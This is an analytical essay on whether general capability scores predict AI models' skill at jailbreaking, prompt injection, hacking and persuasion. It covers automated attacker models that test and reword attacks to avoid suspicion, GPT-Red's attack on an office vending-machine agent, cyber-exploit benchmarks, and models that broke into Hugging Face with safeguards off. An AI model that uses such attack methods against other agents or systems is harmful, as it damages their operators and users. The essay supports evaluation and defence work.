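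The results for the open-weight models are even harder to explain by the capability gap. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash do well on standard capability benchmarks, but even the weakest attacker succeeded against them at least 91% of the time. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each beat Argon in about 3% of scenarios, compared with 1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and they also did better against Gemini 3.6 Flash. Yet 3.6 Flash succeeded against 3.8 Flash only 24% of the time. A single capability score can't explain why Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were slightly better attackers than 3.8 Flash but much easier targets.

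Success rates also varied widely when both models stayed the same. Attackers normally started with strategies that had worked in earlier runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, attacking itself, succeeded in 27% of scenarios with these strategies, 9% without them, and 39% when it started with none but could save new ones as it went. Against the same target, Argon succeeded in 66%, 65% and 95% of scenarios under the same three conditions. The old strategies helped the weaker attacker but made almost no difference to the stronger one, which presumably found its own.

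Kurakin and colleagues also looked for a narrower skill that might explain which models attack well. They compared five attackers' prompt injection results with their scores on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software, and report that targets generally resisted the higher-scoring attackers less often. The rank correlation between ExploitBench score and attack success is 0.9 when Gemini 3.6 Flash is the target and 0.8 when Argon is.

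The sample has only five attackers, and neither correlation reaches the usual threshold for significance. Argon has by far the highest ExploitBench score, 87%, and the highest attack success, so it accounts for much of the pattern. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32%, yet they attacked about equally well. Argon may be better at most things, in which case scores on a mathematics exam might have predicted attack success as well as ExploitBench scores did.

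The study's description of what Argon did differently is more informative. Argon checked the other agents' results more often, settled on promising approaches sooner, and was better at rewording its attempts to avoid suspicion. The rewording could be the social skill Panfilov and colleagues had in mind. The other two behaviours look more like general skill at organising a search.

If robustness is mostly separate from capability, a better formula would keep the attacker's general score and replace the target's with a direct measurement of its robustness. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust target, worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. This suggests that targets can be ranked fairly consistently by robustness, and that a standard set of attacks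 could place a new target in the ranking with fairly little effort. The set would need to be replaced regularly, because developers could train against it.

### The forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues used the law to forecast that human attackers will become ineffective as models improve. They treated a person as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, and gave no source for the figure. It matches the estimate of expert accuracy in "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", which introduced MMLU, an older and easier exam. No individual is likely to score 90% on law, engineering and psychology, and it's unclear how such a score would relate to a person's skill at jailbreaking.

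The forecast is very sensitive to the score assumed for humans. Against a target that scores 90%, the law predicts that a person will succeed on about 30% of goals within 25 tries. Assuming a human score of 80% instead would lower the prediction to 10%, and assuming 95% would raise it to 62%.

Another problem is that the measured gap has little room to widen, however much more capable models become, because leading models already score above 90% on MMLU-Pro. For the predicted human success rate to fall below 1%, the target would have to score about 98.8%, missing only about 150 of the 12,032 questions.

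Later results partly fit the forecast. Kurakin and colleagues describe human attacks in Gray Swan's arena as close to saturation. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from it work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Earlier Gemini models were much more vulnerable. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. But Argon, given all 320 attempts, succeeded against itself in 34% of the DeepMind scenarios, so a strong AI attacker could still succeed.

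The rate below 1% isn't directly comparable to the forecast of 30%, because the law predicts the share of goals achieved within 25 tries, not the success rate per try. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in the competition, yet people achieved 13 of the 37 goals against it. Replayed attacks also understate what people can do, because nobody adapts them to the new target.

The decline also does not show that greater capability caused it. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models so that it could make them more robust. A developer that trained on those attacks would have made its next model resistant to similar ones, even if that model was no more capable in general.

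AI companies still pay people to attack AI systems. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan ran its arena again in June, July and August 2026, and several frontier developers are now sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for prompt injections against commercial agents. New attacks by people on current models would test the forecast much better than replayed ones, especially if the organisers reported success per goal as well as per attempt.

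## Attacks on software and general capability

Software targets such as web servers have no MMLU-Pro score or safety training, so attacks on them can test only the attacker's side of the scaling law. The outcomes of these attacks are also clearer than those of jailbreaks, because a program can usually check whether the attacker obtained a secret file, while someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer was harmful.

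### What cyber evaluations measure

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, a format from hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a short secret, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the attacker must retrieve it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has such tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time. Anthropic gave this model only to selected partners because of its hacking skills.

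Other tests give the model a known flaw and have it write an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw to make a program do something its owner forbids. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tests built by academic groups. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit on a scale of 16 capabilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker chooses. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in browsers, the Linux kernel and other widely used programs, and gives credit only for full success.

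A cyber range is a simulated network that an attacker must work through machine by machine. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Vulnerability discovery, or finding flaws that nobody has pointed out, is the hardest skill to score because the evaluator doesn't know how many flaws exist. Anthropic avoids this problem by grading the severity of the crashes a model causes. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran models on about 7,000 entry points in a thousand open-source projects and rated the worst crash each model could cause on a five-tier scale. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, reached the third tier once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth tier, full control of the program, on ten targets.

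Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the document in which it reports its tests of the model, adds results on CyberGym, where the attacker has to trigger a flaw from a written description. The two models compare as follows:

| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a described flaw | 67% | 83% |
| The Last Ones | Work through a network | 16 of 32 steps on average | 22 of 32 steps on average |
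| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into an exploit | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench | Run any code by means of a known flaw | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |

Anthropic released the two models only two months apart. Scores improved by 0.9 logits on CyberGym and 2.5 on ExploitGym, which suggests that exploitation improved much more than the ability to trigger a flaw, though ExploitGym may just have the steeper slope.

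Counts of successes can also exaggerate an improvement. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and that Mythos Preview did so 181 times. According to the system card, almost every successful run used the same two flaws. Mythos Preview could exploit four different flaws and Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably, so the improvement is clear but much less than ninetyfold.

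### An index for hacking alone

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts about fifteen cyber benchmarks on one scale, the Cyber-ECI, using a version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5). Both were therefore probably ahead of the trend, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain because the intervals overlap.

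The early version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic let outsiders test was very close to GPT-5.5 in ability, so some observers were partly right to think the two models were equally good. The version Anthropic gave to partners in April was stronger. In AISI's tests, the early version completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. A general score and an attack result reported under the same model name can therefore come from different versions of the model.

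Several of the older benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two. Mythos Preview solved every task that Anthropic tried from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Much of its measured lead comes from four harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Epoch AI has since added a Cyber ECI to its public index, on the same scale as the general score. A model with a general score of 155 and a Cyber ECI of 160 does as well on cyber benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. The five-point difference is its residual, the part of its hacking ability that the general score doesn't predict. Epoch AI calculates domain scores from as few as two benchmarks, so some residuals will be mostly noise.

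### Exploitation and discovery

Nearly all the benchmarks in the Cyber-ECI test exploitation, and Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. It knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough for the best models, so it used public records. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed was 142% above their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the June figure was about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview.

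Spending rose at the same time, so this evidence may be weaker than it looks. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had given companies access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to search their own software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks in February 2026. It also reports that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, credited its later finds both to better models and to its own better techniques for running them.

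The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when they tried Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

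Finding flaws depends heavily on budget because an attacker can run many searches in parallel. Repeated tries also narrow the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one, as they do in jailbreaks. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on about a thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. At such prices, the number of flaws an attacker finds may depend more on its budget than on its model's general score. Repetition is less useful for exploiting flaws, especially if the model lacks a skill that every attempt needs. Opus 4.6 failed in nearly all of several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox.

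### How much of a cyber lead is general

A model that is ahead of the cyber trend might be ahead on everything. Only the part of its cyber lead that exceeds its general lead is evidence of a specific cyber skill.

GPT-5.5's general lead can be estimated from Epoch AI's table of ECI scores. A straight line through the models that set new records between September 2024 and March 2026, leaving out OpenAI's Pro versions, rises by 12.7 points a year and reaches 158.6 on 23 April 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The model scored 158.7, almost exactly on the general trend, so its whole three-month lead in hacking looks specific to hacking. But the 90% interval for its general score is equivalent to about two and a half months in either direction. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the part of the lead specific to hacking could be anywhere from zero to about six months.

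Mythos Preview is harder to place because Anthropic scores it on its own version of the general index, which is based mostly on internal benchmarks and isn't comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend, though with wide error bars. To measure the change, it divided the rate of improvement after a break point by the rate before it. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models it used as the break point.

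A ratio s that lasts for m months puts a model (s − 1)m months ahead of the old trend. If the highest ratio is for the most recent break point, and that was Opus 4.6 two months earlier, Mythos Preview's general lead over Anthropic's own trend was about 3.3 × 2, or 6.6 months. Opus 4.6 was about a month behind the industry's best models on the ECI, so the lead over the industry would be closer to five or six months.

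Mythos Preview's cyber lead was seven months, so it may have had little or no specialised hacking ability, even though it became famous for hacking. GPT-5.5 looks more specialised, although its cyber lead was smaller. The estimate for Mythos Preview is very rough because most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for the model, and Anthropic warns that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could raise or lower its score.

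### The case for a general cause

Anthropic also describes Mythos Preview's strength in security as a direct result of its broader capability, reasoning on its page about the model that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find flaws in that software. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have its hacking skills, and that these emerged from improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy".

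The company knows what it trained the model on, so its explanation is better evidence than an outsider's guess. But it is testimony rather than an experimental result, and ordinary programming gives a model relevant practice anyway. The explanation also involves three separate things, code, reasoning and autonomy, so it fits Thomson's picture, in which hacking shares many elements with programming, at least as well as it fits a single general ability.

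Rates of progress provide independent evidence. AISI applies METR's time horizon to cyber tasks, measuring the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. The same page gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, which AISI describes as a related but broader skill, based on METR data.

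The general index gives nearly the same figure. The ECI of the best models has risen by 14 points a year. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of about 5 points went with a doubling of METR's time horizon, so 14 points a year corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. Hacking, software engineering and the general score would be unlikely to advance at such similar rates if nothing connected them. But the connection could be spending, as in the contingent world, where developers pay to improve every domain at once.

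The cyber estimate isn't very stable, either. AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months as recently as November 2025, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then beat both trends by a wide margin. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks show that its time horizon is long but can't measure its length.

AI models can improve at hacking as fast as they improve at software engineering and still be worse at it. Peters, a software engineer who measured cyber horizons as a hobby project in mid-2025, found a doubling time of about five months, but the best models' horizon at 50% success was six minutes, compared with roughly an hour for software engineering. At that rate, the tenfold difference put hacking about 17 months behind. Part of the difference may be artificial, because he took some of his human times from the fastest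 teams in international competitions.

Peters was also surprised that OpenAI's small o4-mini did slightly better than its flagship o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and he attributed this to noise. The result is less surprising given the three models' scores on the general index, 146.4, 147.1 and 145.8, which are so close that the models could come in any order.

### Whole operations

The case that specific skills matter is stronger for complete operations than for single tasks. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from Irregular, a company that runs cyber tests for AI developers, describes a scheme for rating the difficulty of such tests. The scheme divides hacking into six capabilities: finding flaws, building exploits, gathering intelligence, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning the whole operation. Irregular argues that each can improve independently and should have its own score. It based the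 list on studies of real attacks, not on correlations between models' results, so the independence of the six is a judgement. Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber-ECI cover just two of them, so a model could do very well on those benchmarks and still be easily detected in a real network.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests whether a model can combine these skills. The company builds new scenarios from real incidents and keeps them private so that models can't have seen them in training. It observes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, choose between branches or recover from their own mistakes. Developers report the share of runs that a model completes from start to finish. Three of the models in Epoch AI's collection of these results also have a published general score:

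| Model | General ECI (90% interval) | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 152.6 (150.7–156.6) | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 157.7 (155.6–159.8) | 16.6% |

Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, completed 36.7%.

The zeros are partly a floor effect. If a scenario has ten steps and a model succeeds at each with probability 60%, it completes the whole scenario only 0.6% of the time. At 80% per step it completes 11%, and at 90% it completes 35%. Even if its skill at each step improves smoothly, its benchmark score stays near zero for a long time and then rises suddenly. Two models that both score zero may also differ greatly in ability.

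General capability could explain these results without any special hacking skill. If success on CyScenarioBench rises as steeply with the general score as it does on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, then Opus 4.8's result implies success rates of about 7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6% for Muse Spark. Even with a true rate of 7%, a model would fail 30 runs in a row about 11% of the time. On the same assumption, Mythos Preview would need a general score of about 161 to explain its result, and Mythos 5 would need about 163. Both scores are plausible, since Claude Fable 5, released on the same day as Mythos 5, scored 162.5.

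This shows only that a general explanation is possible. The slope comes from another benchmark, and someone who preferred a specific explanation could choose a shallower slope. A fairer test would need several models with nearly equal general scores, and enough partial credit to keep their results above zero.

### Open and closed models

AISI's comparison of open and closed models comes closer to such a test. Anyone can download and modify an open model, whereas a closed one runs only under its developer's control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. AISI used 70 short tasks and its network ranges. Epoch AI's general scores, in brackets, show how well the ECI would have predicted the matches:

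| Open model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (152.0) | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.0) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 (150.0) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (149.2) | Claude Opus 4.5 (150.0) | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) |

On the short tasks, the general score predicts the matches to within three points, which is about as close as the error in the scores allows. It also predicts GLM-5.2's result on the range well. This is good evidence that a general score can place a new model among earlier ones on narrow hacking tasks, even one from a different developer and country.

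Both open models did worse on the range than on the short tasks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than its general score would suggest. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stay on course during a long task. If the problem is staying on course, the model would also struggle with long tasks unrelated to security, and a general score that included more of those tasks would predict the range result better. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

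Open models lag behind closed ones by less in hacking than in general capability. Gemini 3 Pro passed GLM-5.2's general score seven months before GLM-5.2 came out, and GPT-5 passed DeepSeek V4-Pro's more than eight months before V4-Pro came out. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the lags were four and five months. Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open models tune them more heavily for well-known benchmarks. If that had inflated the models' general scores, they should have done worse at hacking than those scores would predict, but on the short tasks they didn't.

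The general index leaves out price, which also affects how dangerous a model is as an attacker. A run on "The Last Ones" cost AISI about $85 with either of the two Opus models and would cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at its developer's advertised rate. An attacker could therefore buy about 70 attempts with DeepSeek, the weaker model, for the price of one with either Opus model.

### Tools, budgets and people

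A model's success also depends on its scaffold, the software that lets it run programs, keep notes and try again. In the standard ExploitBench set-up, Mythos Preview was the only model that exploited a flaw to run arbitrary code. One other model did so for 2 of the 41 flaws, but only with a company's proprietary scaffold. A model's general score is the same whichever scaffold it uses, so the score can't capture differences caused by the scaffold.

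The budget can also change how models compare. AISI limits each short task to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, so that it can compare results over time. It allows 100 million on the ranges and expects that a larger budget would improve results further. Recent models gain the most from a larger budget, so a ranking at a low budget may understate the newest models' lead when a well-funded attacker uses them.

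Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, show how much the set-up can matter. In an earlier study at RAND, an American research institute, people had eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag challenges with help from the best chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder ones, even though some had a background in security. In 2026 the team gave the same challenges to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models act on a computer. With simple instructions and very little human help, the models solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

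General capability alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. The best general score in August 2025 was GPT-5's 150.0, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 152.2 and Opus 4.6 scored 155.0. Even on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a five-point gain would raise a 5% success rate only to about 13%. The models also now acted on their own, whereas before a person had to understand their advice and type in the commands. RAND changed both the model and how it was used, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed. Running an August 2025 model in Claude Code on the same challenges would separate the two effects. The successes also weren't all independent, because in at least one case a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target.

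### From benchmarks to real attacks

AISI's ranges have no defenders to notice and respond to an intruder, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The networks are also weakly protected on purpose. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has access, but AISI can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluators now need tests with active defenders, which are much more expensive to build. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's protections. In another external test, an early version of Mythos Preview couldn't find a new way out of a fully updated, properly configured sandbox, which isolates a program from other systems.

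The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, targeted a real company. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released, both with their safeguards switched off. They used at least three previously unknown flaws in the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face. Because nobody had designed these systems to be beaten, the incident is better evidence of real ability than a result on any cyber range.

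Epoch AI argues that the models' ability to do this shouldn't have surprised anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol could already take over AISI's simulated company network consistently, and it had found new flaws in widely used software and mobile devices during one of Irregular's tests. The argument seems right, although Epoch AI made it after the event and hadn't given a probability beforehand. A single success is also weak evidence of how often such attacks would work, because nobody knows how many similar attempts would have failed.

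Cyber benchmarks gave much more warning than the general score. GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI was 161.1, almost exactly on the earlier general trend for a model released that July, but Epoch AI describes its Cyber ECI as a very large leap over the previous trend. The unreleased model complicates this comparison, because it may have done the harder parts of the attack and its general score isn't public.

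## What changes when a model is trained for or against attacking

If a developer can change how well a model attacks without changing its general capability, a general capability score will sometimes mispredict how dangerous a model is, even if scores and attack skill correlate well among finished models. Several groups have changed attack skill directly, some by training models to attack other models or to persuade people, and others by removing material about hacking or dangerous biology from the training data. Most of them measured attack success much more carefully than general capability, so it is often unclear how much general capability changed too.

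### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI trained GPT-Red to find prompt injections and jailbreaks, and keeps it inside the company. According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever led to success. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack worked on a defending model. OpenAI trained the defending models at the same time, rewarding them for resisting the attack and finishing their own work. The whole run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent commercial models.

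In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from Gray Swan's prompt injection competition that GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

Attack training accounts for only part of this difference. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as people. When it could test drafts on the target and revise them, it did much better, and GPT-Red, which could also test drafts, did better still. The effect of the training is therefore the gap between the two models when both could test drafts, which is smaller than 71 points. GPT-Red tended to run more tests, but this doesn't account for the whole gap, because it also succeeded more often than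 GPT-5.5 when both ran the same number.

Going from 13% to 84% is a gain of 3.6 logits. At the jailbreaking law's slope of 1.73, an attacker would need about 2 more logits of general capability to gain that much, equivalent to going from 50% to 89% on MMLU-Pro. This comparison is rough because the law describes jailbreaks by much weaker models, but it suggests that attack training and a chance to practise on the target can together help an attacker as much as a very large increase in general capability.

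A second test used ten data-theft tasks against a version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red had the same tools and did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. General capability was apparently enough for the easy attacks, and GPT-Red's training mattered for the harder ones. A test with only easy tasks would not have shown the effect of that training.

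GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. Its skill therefore carried over to a system it hadn't trained on. GPT-5.5 didn't attempt the same attack, so that model might have succeeded too.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 as attackers but did not compare them on general benchmarks. They mixed ordinary tasks into GPT-Red's training to keep it good at following instructions and writing code, so its general score is probably close to GPT-5.5's. But the large amount of extra training could also have made it better at any long task. To rule this out, OpenAI could give a copy of GPT-5.5 the same amount of extra training without any attacks and compare it with GPT-Red as an attacker.

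Smaller experiments in the same paper show that the result depends on what the attacker practises against. Attackers trained against a fixed defender got better at beating it but did worse against others. Attackers trained against a single improving defender often settled on a narrow range of attacks, and adding more defenders made their attacks more varied. Attacking therefore seems to be partly a collection of skills for beating particular targets, and a model can gain some without the others.

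OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist them. GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios fell below 4%, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in tests on attack categories and task types that OpenAI had left out of its training. GPT-5.6 is newer than the models OpenAI compared it with, so the training may not account for all of the improvement. But the result supports the view that developers can change a target's robustness largely independently of its capability.

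### A small model trained to attack

Training can also improve a much weaker attacker. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, with about 36,000 prompts that each asked for an attack with a particular goal. Another language model judged whether each attack had worked. The success rate rose from 34% to 85% on new prompts with the same goals, and from 20.87% to 29.35% on goals that the attacker hadn't trained on.

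Those figures are for the version that did best in validation, which the team ran before the final test. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the unfamiliar goals. The first version's lower figure is the fairer estimate, because a developer choosing in advance would have picked the version that did best in validation.

Measured in logits, the gain on unfamiliar goals was only about a fifth of the gain on familiar ones. This suggests that the model learned mostly how to achieve particular goals and only a little about attacking in general. Consistent with this, success on some unfamiliar goals peaked early and then fell as training continued. The comparison is inexact because a language model judged the attacks with familiar goals, while fixed programs judged the others. For some unfamiliar goals, both the trained and the untrained model scored zero because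 the prompts no longer matched what the program checked.

Some of the improvement may also come from a greater willingness to write attacks. Padmakumar and colleagues deliberately started from a model with safety training, whereas Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals first. If the original Qwen3-8B sometimes refused to write an attack and the trained version no longer did, the success rate would have risen even with no gain in skill. Training also rewarded answers in the right format, so the model could score higher without attacking better. Counting refusals and badly formatted answers separately would show how much of the gain is skill.

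The main results don't include general benchmarks. Practice at writing attacks is unlikely to have made an 8-billion-parameter model much better at mathematics or law, so its MMLU-Pro score probably changed little while its success on familiar goals more than doubled.

### Training models to persuade people

Deceiving people takes some of the same skills as honest political persuasion, which isn't itself an attack. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in total. People talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their opinions on one of 707 political issues.

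Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A model trained with ten times as much compute moved opinions by about 1.6 points more on a 100-point scale. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by more than that trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. The choice of prompt increased persuasiveness by up to 27%, and post-training, which follows a model's initial learning from text, increased it by up to 51%. If a model moves opinions by 10 points, a 27% increase adds 2.7 points, which is about what the trend predicts for 50 times as much training compute.

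The effect of prompting is the clearest evidence that persuasion can change while general capability stays the same. A new prompt doesn't change the model, so its existing benchmark scores stay the same. One of the post-training methods was similar. The model wrote at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, became about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. If persuasion matters in jailbreaks, as the correlation with social-science scores suggests, a psychology exam would not detect this kind of improvement.

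Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by AI models and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A benchmark that rewards factual accuracy could therefore rank an attacking model lower as the model became better at persuading people.

General capability seems to matter mostly up to a certain level. In an earlier experiment, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg and other colleagues showed 25,982 people messages from 24 models of very different sizes. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Whether the messages were coherent and on topic could explain the difference, and nearly all of the larger models wrote messages that were both.

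Both studies measured the political opinions of people who had agreed to take part in research. Fraud may depend more on general capability. A model that poses as an employee's manager has to research the company, keep its story consistent over several days and respond to unexpected questions. This work more closely resembles the long tasks on which stronger models do better, so the weak effect of size on political persuasion may not apply to fraud.

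### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has instead made a model worse at hacking. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as post-training increased, and traced this to security-related text in a middle stage of training and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

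Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had trained on the security material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its choice. The version trained on the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

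Removing the security material therefore undid only a small part of the improvement over K3, though the percentages make that part look smaller than it was. The success rate fell from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the failure rate. The extra post-training added 3.0 logits with the security material and 2.2 without it, so removing the material reduced the gain by about 27%. The result is similar if every attempt at a task has an equal, independent chance of success, which would be 12% for K3, 54% for the version with the security material and 43% for the released version.

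The drop may also be partly due to chance. The three percentages correspond to 7, 19 and 17 tasks out of 21, the smallest number of tasks that could produce them. If the test had only 21 tasks, the model succeeded at two fewer tasks after the removal, and a difference at least that large would appear by chance about two times in three. The percentages also fit a test of 200 tasks, in which case chance would be an unlikely explanation. The improvement over K3 is clear either way, because even with 21 tasks, a gap as large as the one between 7 and 17 would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

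General scores rose as well. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines ten evaluations, including coding, science and office work, in its Intelligence Index. K3.1 Pro scores 55 points on the index (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), compared with 44 for K3 and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 (Schock, 2026, *Aufholjagd*). Moonshot's launch post on the Kimi blog reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic computer tasks, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

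These scores are for the version without the security material. A model can therefore score near the top on general benchmarks after this kind of removal, but the removal may still have lowered its general ability. To find out, Moonshot would have to run the same benchmarks on the version that kept the material. If that version also scored 55, the removal would have lowered only hacking ability. With a score of 57, some of the drop in hacking might be because the removal made the model slightly worse at everything.

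Moonshot's comparison is still better evidence about where hacking skill comes from than Anthropic's statement that it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. Maier writes that nobody trained Kimi to hack on purpose either, but a model that practises security tasks during reinforcement learning has had some relevant training. Moonshot tested how much those tasks mattered by removing them, and most of the improvement remained. This could be because general coding practice transfers to hacking, the extra training helped the model stay on course in long tasks, or the filter missed some security material. K3 had also learned about security in its original training, and later practice could have taught it to use that knowledge better.

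Other tests show that even before Moonshot removed anything, K3 was weaker at hacking than its general capability would suggest. NIST reports that in joint tests by the British and American government institutes, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of "The Last Ones", while the best US models completed 28.5. K3 was also far behind the leading US models on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This could happen if the outputs covered ordinary work but few exploits, perhaps because the stronger model refused to write them.

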